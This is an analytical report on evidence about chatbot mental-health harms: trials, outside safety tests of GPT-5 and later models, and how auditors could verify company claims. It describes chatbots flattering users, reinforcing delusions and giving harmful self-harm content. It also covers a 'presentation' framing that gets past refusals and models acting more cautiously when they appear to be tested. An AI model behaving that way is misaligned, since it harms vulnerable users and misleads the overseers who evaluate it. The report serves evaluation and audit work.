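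Sycophancy does small but measurable harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Their chatbots had the same instructions on tone and style and differed only in how they responded to users' views, so the difference in satisfaction is good evidence about sycophancy in particular.

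Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, one group for 14 days and the other for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the difference was still there two weeks after the experiment. Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

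This is the most direct evidence so far about ordinary users, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

Other trials found benefits or no effect. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a three-week feasibility trial, both a therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT reduced depressive symptoms compared with no intervention. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial comparing the companion chatbot Replika with word games. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants, according to the summary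 in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The choice of comparison may explain part of the difference between these results, because word games give people something to do every day, while people who receive nothing know that they are missing out.

The average effects are small, go in both directions, and show little about rare and severe harm. In a trial of 2,000 people, a condition that affects 0.07% would appear in one or two of them. Even if nobody in the trial had a crisis, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%.

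Companies could run a far larger comparison when they introduce a new model gradually, by choosing at random who gets it first and comparing how often signs of psychosis appear in the two groups. Detecting a 10% rise from a rate of 0.07% would take roughly 2.3 million users in each group, or somewhat more with an imperfect classifier, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. False flags would largely cancel out if they were equally common in both groups, though a new model might change how people write and so change the classifier's error rate. The experiment would show whether the new model was worse than the old one, but it couldn't show whether either was worse than using no chatbot.

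### What "evidence-based" detection can mean

Several US states now require chatbot operators to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's article for the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, argues that it is unclear which methods would qualify. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicide or self-harm outside strict clinical settings.

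Research on prediction supports that doubt. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of programs that try to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. The programs identified 45–82% of the people who went on to the predicted outcome (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 91–95% of those who did not (specificity). Only 6–17% of the people they classed as high risk went on to the outcome. The paper concluded that such programs are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

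But a chatbot's classifier has an easier task than predicting a death months ahead. It classifies what a person has just written, and someone who states a plan gives far stronger evidence than a hospital record does. Hanson accepts that language models handle explicit statements well. They are much less consistent with passive suicidal thoughts, such as when someone wishes not to exist but has no plan. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis referral.

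A regulator could ask for several kinds of evidence. The easiest to collect is how often a company's flags match the judgments of clinicians who read the same text, but this measure is less reliable where clinicians disagree with each other. Proof that flagged users come to harm more often than other users would be stronger evidence, but a company would need health records to obtain it. Neither would show that a crisis referral helps, which requires comparing users who received one with similar users who did not.

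How accurate detection must be also depends on what happens after a flag. If only 12% of flags are right, 88 of every 100 helpline messages go to people who did not need one, which may be an acceptable nuisance. The same error rate would be very hard to defend if each flag sent police to someone's door. The share of flags that are right depends on who is being screened. Spittal and colleagues calculate that a test of fixed strength would be right about 66% of the time when it predicts further self-harm among people recently discharged after self-harm, but only 0.1% of the time when it predicts suicide in the general population, which is close to the population that general-purpose chatbots serve.

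Better detection reduces users' privacy, because operators must analyze intimate conversations and keep sensitive data. Some states' privacy laws restrict the use of inferences about a person's health. Hanson also expects missed cases of passive suicidal thinking to distort the referral counts that many of the new laws require. If a company reports fewer crisis referrals than the year before, its users may be doing better, or its classifier may be missing more cases.

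## What do outside tests show about the companies' claims?

Researchers outside the companies can't read users' conversations, but they can send a chatbot their own messages and study its replies. This is called a black-box test, and it doesn't require the company's permission. Most testers use the application programming interface (API), which connects other software to a model, because it lets them send thousands of messages automatically. Ordinary users use an app or website instead.

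Tests since 2025 mostly support OpenAI's claim that its newer models encourage delusions less than GPT-4o did. They also show that leading chatbots respond well when someone mentions suicide explicitly at the start of a conversation. The chatbots' behavior later in the conversation is less reassuring, and by one measure newer models do worse than the versions they replaced. No outsider has checked the 65–80% improvement that OpenAI reports.

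### Was GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o?

In 2025 outside testers reached opposite conclusions about GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August to replace GPT-4o. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. The group's researchers also tried saying that the request was for a presentation, a common way to get around a refusal. GPT-5 gave more harmful replies than GPT-4o, and it encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

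The 99% figure may sound worse than it is because the Center counted suggestions for continuing the conversation. Those would seem to include both offers to help someone write to a friend and offers of more dangerous detail.

Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that OpenAI objected that the Center had tested the API, which lacks some of the ChatGPT app's safeguards, and had done so before OpenAI's October improvements. The missing safeguards affect how many users would have seen the harmful replies, but assuming the Center accessed both models in the same way, they don't explain why the newer one did worse.

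In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) later ran 30 of the Center's prompts 100 times each on three versions of GPT-5. The general-purpose models gave harmful replies to 54% of the prompts about eating disorders and 45% of those about substance use, so chance alone does not explain the Center's result. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash and benefits if general-purpose models look bad. The researchers did not rerun the prompts on GPT-4o, so only the Center's test supports the claim that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o.

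The MIT Media Lab was more favorable to GPT-5. A New York Times investigation of ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality, excerpted on the lab's website, reported that the lab found the model "significantly improved" in conversations that imitated mental health crises, although it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. The Times was probably referring to the lab's study *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned 18 publicly reported cases into 2,160 scenarios in which a user's condition worsens in stages, ran each scenario on four models, and used another model to judge whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

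GPT-5's replies improved the situation 86.7% of the time on average, compared with 57.2% for Google's Gemma 3, 43.8% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 25.8% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play. GPT-5 was weakest on addiction, at 71.6%. It also did worse when the signs of a crisis were faint. About 21% of its replies in the first stage of a crisis made things worse, compared with 7% in the fourth.

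These are good results for GPT-5, but they can't show that it improved on GPT-4o, because the researchers didn't test any older OpenAI models. GPT-5 also wrote the simulated users' messages, and the smaller GPT-5-mini graded the replies one at a time, without the earlier conversation as context.

The best direct comparison is *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study that tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the ChatGPT website as well as the API. The researchers instructed Kimi K2, a Chinese model, to play a user drawn to conspiracies, pseudoscience or manic ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns and graded each reply. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply.

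The threefold difference is a rough estimate, since it is based on only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access route. It also doesn't contradict the Center's finding, because the Princeton team studied delusions and the Center mostly asked for dangerous information. GPT-5 could have become both less flattering and easier to talk into answering a harmful question.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI with teen accounts. They tested Claude with an ordinary account because Anthropic requires users to be adults. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covers 13 conditions, from anxiety to psychosis, in both single questions and long conversations. It reports that replies to explicit statements about suicide and self-harm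 had "improved significantly", which supports the companies' claims about the problem they had worked on most.

In long conversations, however, the chatbots' safeguards weakened. The chatbots missed signs of mania, psychosis and eating disorders that the testers had spread over several messages, and often offered a medical or lifestyle explanation instead. Common Sense Media rated the risk to teenagers "unacceptable" and advised them not to use chatbots for emotional support. The testers did not examine systems that notify parents, so the rating covers the chatbots' replies, not all of the companies' protections for teenagers.

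### Do newer models keep getting better?

The tests of 2025 are now history, since the companies have replaced those models several times. Researchers have meanwhile compared more generations of models.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a testing system that uses one language model to play a vulnerable user and another to judge the chatbot. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. SIM-VAIL's users respond to what the chatbot writes, whereas the MIT team wrote its users' messages in advance. Running all 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

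Newer models behaved better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for "concerning behavior" and Grok 4 the highest. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with users in mania or psychosis. The researchers argue that kindness can do harm when it reinforces the user's symptoms. For example, reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder that nothing is contaminated brings relief, which makes them more likely to ask again.

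Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the users' messages, which may be ones it handles well. The grading is less of a concern because judge models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.9. One of the two corresponding authors works at Microsoft AI, whose chatbot was not among the nine tested.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of real conversation from Jared Moore's earlier research on delusional spirals. They come from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. At each user message, the researchers gave a newer model the conversation so far and had it write the next reply.

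GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions or behaved in related ways 15.6% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked these conversations for their harmful replies. The fairer comparison is with GPT-4o, which had a rate of 50.3% when they ran it on the same material. GPT-5.4's rate is a little over two-thirds lower. This is close to the 65% reduction that OpenAI claimed for psychosis, mania and delusions in October 2025, although OpenAI was comparing two versions of GPT-5 and this test covers a later model.

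OpenAI's models improved unevenly, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, at 32.3%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged personal attachment about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) found some evidence of improvement when it tested 15 models on a scripted 30-day descent into psychosis. GPT-4o first treated the user's messages as a clinical problem on day 22, and GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did.

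### How do the models of late 2026 do?

The clearest evidence against steady improvement comes from a September 2026 study, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026). It covers 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each beginning with a user disclosing suicidal thoughts. When the chatbot recommended a crisis line, a clinician, a friend or other outside help, the user declined. The script allowed up to ten refusals and then changed the subject to medieval history.

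The chatbots all recommended help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed in how long they continued after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot stopped after fewer refusals. The largest drops, of about half, were in the two OpenAI pairs.

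A chatbot that stops recommending outside help sooner is not necessarily less safe. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies after the subject changed. Nobody has tested which approach gets more people to accept help. Two other patterns are harder to defend. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the person from seeking it, and the chatbots that stopped recommending it soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support.

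*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of skills. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and clinicians listed what a good reply to each should contain. The best of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Reference replies that clinicians had revised met 98.7%.

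The models were good at avoiding both harm and moralizing, but weaker at calming the person down and pointing to specific help. Even when a model fully recognized the crisis, its replies in 35.3% of conversations omitted at least one step the clinicians wanted. Most of those replies still offered some route to human help.

Rein and colleagues did this work at Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025, so it is not an independent test of Meta's products. Meta's models took the top three places. Replacing all three models that graded the replies left the ranking almost unchanged, so biased grading is unlikely to explain Meta's result. The ranking did, however, depend on the length of replies.

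*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) shows again that a good first reply guarantees little. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both immediately asked a simulated suicidal teenager about her intentions, but their rates of high-intensity harm were still 8–12% and 10–23%, respectively.

### Why do the testers disagree?

The tests differ in so many ways that two of them rarely measure the same thing.

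| Test | User's messages | Access | Did newer models do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Short prompts | API | No, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Written in advance by GPT-5 | Model without the app's instructions | No older OpenAI model tested |
| Common Sense Media | Single questions and long conversations | Consumer accounts | Yes, on explicit mentions of suicide |
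| Kirgis and colleagues | Played by Kimi K2 | Website and API | Yes, on delusions |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API | Yes, except Grok |
| Moore and colleagues | Real transcripts | API | Often, but not uniformly |
| Nepal and colleagues | Fixed script | API | No, they gave up on referral sooner |

Short tests can miss differences between chatbots and failures that appear in longer conversations. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, 17 chatbots were nearly indistinguishable on their first replies, and differences appeared only later. On DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single exchanges and 68.5% on conversations that mostly had three user messages. Real conversations in which users spiral run to hundreds or thousands of messages. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the start of a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm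 rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This result is in tension with OpenAI's figure of more than 95% "reliability" in long conversations, which OpenAI doesn't define.

Simulated users can behave unrealistically. In one Princeton conversation, the simulated user reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while apparently typing throughout, and ChatGPT did not question this. Real transcripts avoid this problem, but the user in the transcript was answering GPT-4o, so a newer model has to continue a conversation that it might never have let develop. That fairly tests whether the newer model can recover, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would get into such a conversation.

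Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash's results on published tests with its performance in 20,000 real conversations. On the tests, which covered suicide and self-harm, its failure rates ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%. In the conversations, clinicians found no case in which a user at risk of suicide failed to receive crisis resources, and three in which a mention of self-harm did not trigger them. Those three cases are 0.015% of all conversations or, more usefully, 0.38% of those that an automated judge had flagged as possibly relevant.

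Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers tested Ash's model alone, without the separate classifier that monitors real conversations and displays crisis information. Clinicians also read only conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed, so the true failure rate could be higher. The comparison still shows how far a test score can be from the rate in actual use. But it covers one specialized product, studied by its maker, and provides little evidence about the rate for ChatGPT.

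OpenAI was right that the API and the app can behave differently, but the app is not always safer. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the website showed more harmful behavior. In its documentation, OpenAI had presented the API versions the researchers tested as a way to study the chatbot's behavior.

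*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with their API versions between March and May 2026. On tests of general ability, social bias and sycophancy, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Giving them the leaked parts of the apps' hidden instructions did not reliably close the gap. Nobody has made a comparison this large for replies to people in crisis.

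A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. In August 2025 the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior on the Princeton prompts. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed. This gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that the Center's results were out of date, although the Center may have tested a different version.

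**Grading.** The two Princeton assistants who graded each conversation agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. Language models may be no worse at grading. In *K-Bench* (2026), model judges matched the clinicians' consensus on the severity of risk 82.5% of the time, while pairs of clinicians matched each other 75.3% of the time. A consensus is easier to match than one person's opinion, so these figures don't show that models are better judges than clinicians. The grader that Moore and colleagues used was right in 77.9% of cases, which is accurate enough to detect a fall from 50% to 16% but not to rank models whose scores are a few points apart.

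How a test defines failure can matter more than who grades it. One test by Stamatis and colleagues measures how often a model directly answers 30 questions related to suicide. GPT-5 did so 54.4% of the time, and the paper's abstract includes this figure in a range for "enabling or harmful content". But GPT-5 directly answered every question clinicians had rated very low risk and none they had rated very high risk. The results for the second-highest risk level are more worrying. GPT-5 directly answered those questions 33.6% of the time, GPT-5.1 78.8% and GPT-5.2 56.2%.

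### What can a black-box test establish?

A single transcript is enough to prove that a model can fail in a certain way, and to refute a company's claim that it never does. If testers run the same script enough times on two versions of a model, they can also show which one fails more often on that script.

Good test results prove less than bad ones. If a tester runs 150 conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate in conversations like those could still be as high as 2%. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a 2% failure rate would affect 24,000 of them.

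A test can't show how often a failure reaches real users, because that also depends on how many real conversations resemble the test and how many failures the app's other safeguards stop. Suppose a model fails in 30% of test conversations. If all 1.2 million people had conversations like those and no other safeguard worked, the failure would reach 360,000 of them a week. With the same test result, it would reach 360 a week if only one in a hundred people had such conversations and other safeguards stopped nine failures in ten.

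Testers also tend to leave out the users who worry clinicians most. The Princeton team used temporary chats, and Wang and colleagues switched off the chatbots' memory, so that earlier conversations would not affect the results and the tests would be easier to repeat. But a person several weeks into a delusion may be using a chatbot that draws on everything they have told it, and only the company has the records of those conversations.

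## What would an auditor have to see and do to check a claim?

An auditor with access to those records could check OpenAI's October 2025 claims that undesired replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% and that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The statistical methods are standard, but obtaining the right conversations and letting outsiders read them is harder.

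### A scheme for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for audits of AI companies. Steven Adler is one of its 48 authors. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, an outside party uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best.

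An auditor who verifies that failures fell by 65% still needs a standard to judge whether the remaining failure rate is acceptable, because a company's claim could be true even if its product isn't safe enough. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no detailed and widely accepted criteria exist yet.

Their scheme covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security and what they call "emergent social phenomena". The last category includes emotional dependence on chatbots, AI psychosis and the facilitation of self-harm. They found that companies' own safety policies only partly cover this category.

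They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. For example, OpenAI's GPT-Live scored worse on emotional reliance than the voice model it replaced, and auditors who examined only the text model would miss that.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and the audit costs more. They describe the costs below as loose estimates.

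| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Replies from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of test logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
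| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; any record, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, computer hardware and unannounced visits | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

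Checking a claim about mental health probably requires a level 2 audit. A level 1 auditor accepts most of what the company says, while a level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and can catch cherry-picked results. But Brundage and colleagues do not mention users' conversations when they list what a level 2 auditor can access, and those conversations are the main evidence for both of OpenAI's claims.

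### Checking the 65% improvement

The auditor would first need the version of OpenAI's unpublished taxonomy that the company used in October 2025. Before looking at any data, the auditor would write down which conversations count as suicide-related, which replies count as undesired and what result would confirm the claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, known as pre-registration, because it stops auditors from adjusting the test to fit the result. They also want auditors to be free to set their own criteria. The auditor would have the replies graded by both OpenAI's taxonomy and the clinicians' own standards, because the claim could be true under the taxonomy even if the taxonomy itself is poor.

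The definition should also separate minor failures from serious ones. Whitmer, McAlister and Huberty (2026) argue in *What Evidence Should a Safety Claim Require?* that a mental health safety claim should name the severity of failure it covers, from a cold or insufficient reply to knowingly enabling harm. For example, if the old model gave 90 cold replies and 10 dangerous ones per 1,000 replies, and the new model gives 25 and 10, undesired replies have fallen by 65%, but users are as likely as before to get a dangerous one.

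The auditor needs both the August and October versions of GPT-5, along with the hidden instructions, filters and other settings that each ran with. OpenAI would have to keep the August version working after retiring it.

The auditor could compare the two models in two ways. One is to give both models the same conversations and have each write the next reply. This isolates the effect of the model, but at least one of them would be continuing a conversation that the user had with another model. The other is to compare the replies that users received before and after the change. That is closer to what OpenAI claimed, but users might have been discussing different things in October than in August. If both methods showed a similar fall, neither weakness would matter much.

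**Choosing the conversations.** OpenAI should not choose which conversations the auditor checks. The auditor could ask for a list of every conversation from the relevant weeks and sample from it using random numbers that the company can't predict. But OpenAI estimates that only one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so nearly all of a purely random sample would be irrelevant.

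The auditor therefore needs a classifier to find likely cases, but using OpenAI's own could make the chatbot look safer than it is. That classifier may be best at spotting explicit statements about suicide, which chatbots also handle best. A fairer sample would include conversations that scored just below OpenAI's threshold and others that the auditor's own classifier found.

For this step, an auditor needs to talk to staff as well as read records. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says. The staff who produced the 65% figure could explain how many other baselines, weeks or definitions they tried first, which matters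 because even a correctly calculated figure is much less impressive if it was the best of ten.

To have the replies graded, the auditor would remove the models' names, shuffle the replies and give each one to at least two clinicians whom OpenAI had not employed. Blinding would be imperfect because models have recognizable styles.

The clinicians will disagree, as the three psychiatrists did in the study by Jafari and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The researchers advise against averaging such ratings, because the average may not match any clinician's view of a good reply. The auditor could instead calculate the improvement separately for each clinician. Disagreements over particular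 replies hardly matter if every clinician's ratings show a large improvement, but the auditor should report it if any clinician's ratings show none.

Ordinary grading mistakes can make a true claim look false. Suppose the old model really fails in 10% of replies and the new one in 3.5%, a fall of 65%. If clinicians wrongly fail 5% of good replies and wrongly pass 20% of bad ones, they will record failure rates of 12.5% and 7.6%, a fall of only 39%. Before accusing a company of exaggeration, the auditor should estimate these error rates, for example by having a panel discuss and regrade a random subset of replies.

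**Recomputing the fall.** If the old model fails in a share *a* of replies and the new one in a share *b*, the fall is 1 − b/a. With *n* replies from each model, a standard way to get a 95% range is to multiply and divide the ratio b/a by exp(1.96s), where

s = √[(1 − a)/(na) + (1 − b)/(nb)]

All three rows below show a measured fall of 65%.

| Replies graded per model | Failures, old model | Failures, new model | 95% range for the fall |
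|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 70 | 55–73% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 7 | 18–85% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 70 | 54–73% |

Precision depends mainly on the number of failures, not the number of replies. Without OpenAI's starting failure rate, outsiders can't tell how large a sample an audit would need. If two clinicians each spent three minutes on every reply, the last row would take 2,000 hours of their time. A language model could grade most of the replies more cheaply, with clinicians grading a random subset to measure and correct its errors. Testing both models on the same conversations would usually narrow the range too.

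**An auditor would have to check that the tested model is the deployed one.** Brundage and colleagues suggest that level 2 auditors develop statistical signatures of models. An auditor could send the same prompts many times to the audited copy and, through ordinary accounts, to the public app. If the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain, the systems are not the same.

The same model can behave differently after a change to its hidden instructions, its filters or the rules that route messages among several models. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". An auditor therefore has to check more than whether the models themselves match.

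A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do.

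Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being checked, which is a good argument for using logs of real conversations. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. He is right that this limits sampling as a safety measure, but an auditor can still use it to check a claim about the past.

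The auditor might conclude only that undesired replies in conversations flagged for suicide risk fell by 55–73% between the August and October versions, and that there were too few dangerous replies to show a trend. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to name the model version and settings it depends on, and to expire when those change. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

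### Checking the 0.15%

The direct method is to choose weekly users at random and have clinicians read everything each of them wrote that week. For a true share *p* and a margin of error *d*, the number of users required is about

1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the prevalence p is 0.15% and the margin of error d is a tenth of that, an auditor would need to sample about 256,000 users, of whom fewer than 400 would be true cases. At five minutes per user, one clinician would need more than ten years of full-time work to review them.

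Sampling by classifier score is much cheaper. The auditor reads messages from many of the flagged users and fewer of the rest, then weights each group by its real size. Suppose the classifier flags 0.2% of 800 million users, or 1.6 million people. Clinicians read the messages of 2,000 of them and find that 60% are true cases. That implies 960,000 true cases among the flagged users, give or take about 34,000.

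The remaining uncertainty comes from users the classifier did not flag. If clinicians read the messages of 3,000 of them and find no case, the classifier could still be missing one user in 1,000, by the same arithmetic that applies to false flags, or about 800,000 more people. The true prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.12% to 0.22%, and the upper figure is almost 50% higher than OpenAI's.

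If the auditor read the conversations of 30,000 unflagged users and found no case, that would cut the possible number of missed people to about 80,000. The full check would still need only an eighth as many users as the simple random sample. The auditor could also concentrate on users who scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely.

That is less helpful for finding people whom the classifier scores near zero, such as someone who hints at suicide while writing about something else. A second classifier that works differently, or complaints from families, could identify some of them. Each person found this way would prove that the low-scoring group contains cases, but not how many.

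The auditor also needs the conversations from the period the estimate is based on. OpenAI may have since deleted some of them, including at users' request. If so, an auditor could check the method on a more recent week but couldn't confirm the original figure.

### Can outsiders read the conversations without violating users' privacy?

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, without agreeing to let an auditor read them. A leak could be devastating, and fear of one might stop someone from asking for help. These are good reasons for caution, but a company could also use them as an excuse to refuse an audit. OpenAI already has staff who read disturbing conversations, so an audit there would add to the number of people who read them.

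Redaction is the simplest protection. Software can remove names, addresses and phone numbers, but a person's story may still identify them, for example if a nurse describes an accident that made the local news. Redacting the story as well could remove what the clinician needs to judge the risk.

A secure room protects against copying. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, with legal penalties for leaks. Businesses use similar "clean rooms" when a potential buyer needs to examine a rival's secrets before a merger. This arrangement suits clinicians, who have to read whole conversations, although it still lets a stranger read them.

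Checking a count may not require anyone outside the company to read the underlying data. An auditor can send a program to run on the company's machines and receive only totals. The system has to withhold small totals, because comparing a count that includes a person with one that excludes them would reveal that person's status. The auditor also has to trust that the program ran on complete and genuine data.

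Secure enclaves are sealed areas of a processor that protect data even from the machine's owner, so they could also protect the auditor's tests from the company. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The trial used software from OpenMined, but so far it has covered only small systems that were not in public use.

Asking users for consent is the most respectful option, but it can badly distort a prevalence estimate. If 20% of all users agreed to share their conversations but only 10% of suicidal users did, a true rate of 0.15% would appear to be 0.075%. Some people in crisis may also be in no state to decide. A comparison of two models on the same conversations is less distorted because the selection affects both, though the result might not hold for people who refused.

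It would probably be best for the auditor's programs to do the counting on the company's machines while clinicians read redacted samples in a secure room. A few thousand conversations might be enough to check the improvement, but the prevalence audit described above would require reading the messages of about 32,000 people. That would be a real loss of privacy, and it would produce only one reliable number.

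### What happened when outsiders reviewed Anthropic's evidence

The best-documented reviews of a developer's non-public evidence concern dangers other than mental health harms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count an earlier review among the first level 1 audits.

In spring 2026, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied an internal review, some results from its monitoring for a speedup in AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also had material from a previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages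 that Anthropic had removed from the public report.

Much of the argument depended on the survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five did not initially choose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

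METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had in effect counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the lowest answer covered any probability below 50%, so an employee who saw a 40% chance of a dangerous capability would have counted as evidence against it. An auditor of chatbot replies might similarly find that ungraded replies had been counted as safe.

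METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of such automation. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave other internal evidence out of the public report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

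The review took about two months, from 6 March to publication in May. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote a second version of the review without its objection to the survey summary. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original, so readers could see both the error and the expected correction. The result is modest, but public documents alone would not have revealed the missing answer.

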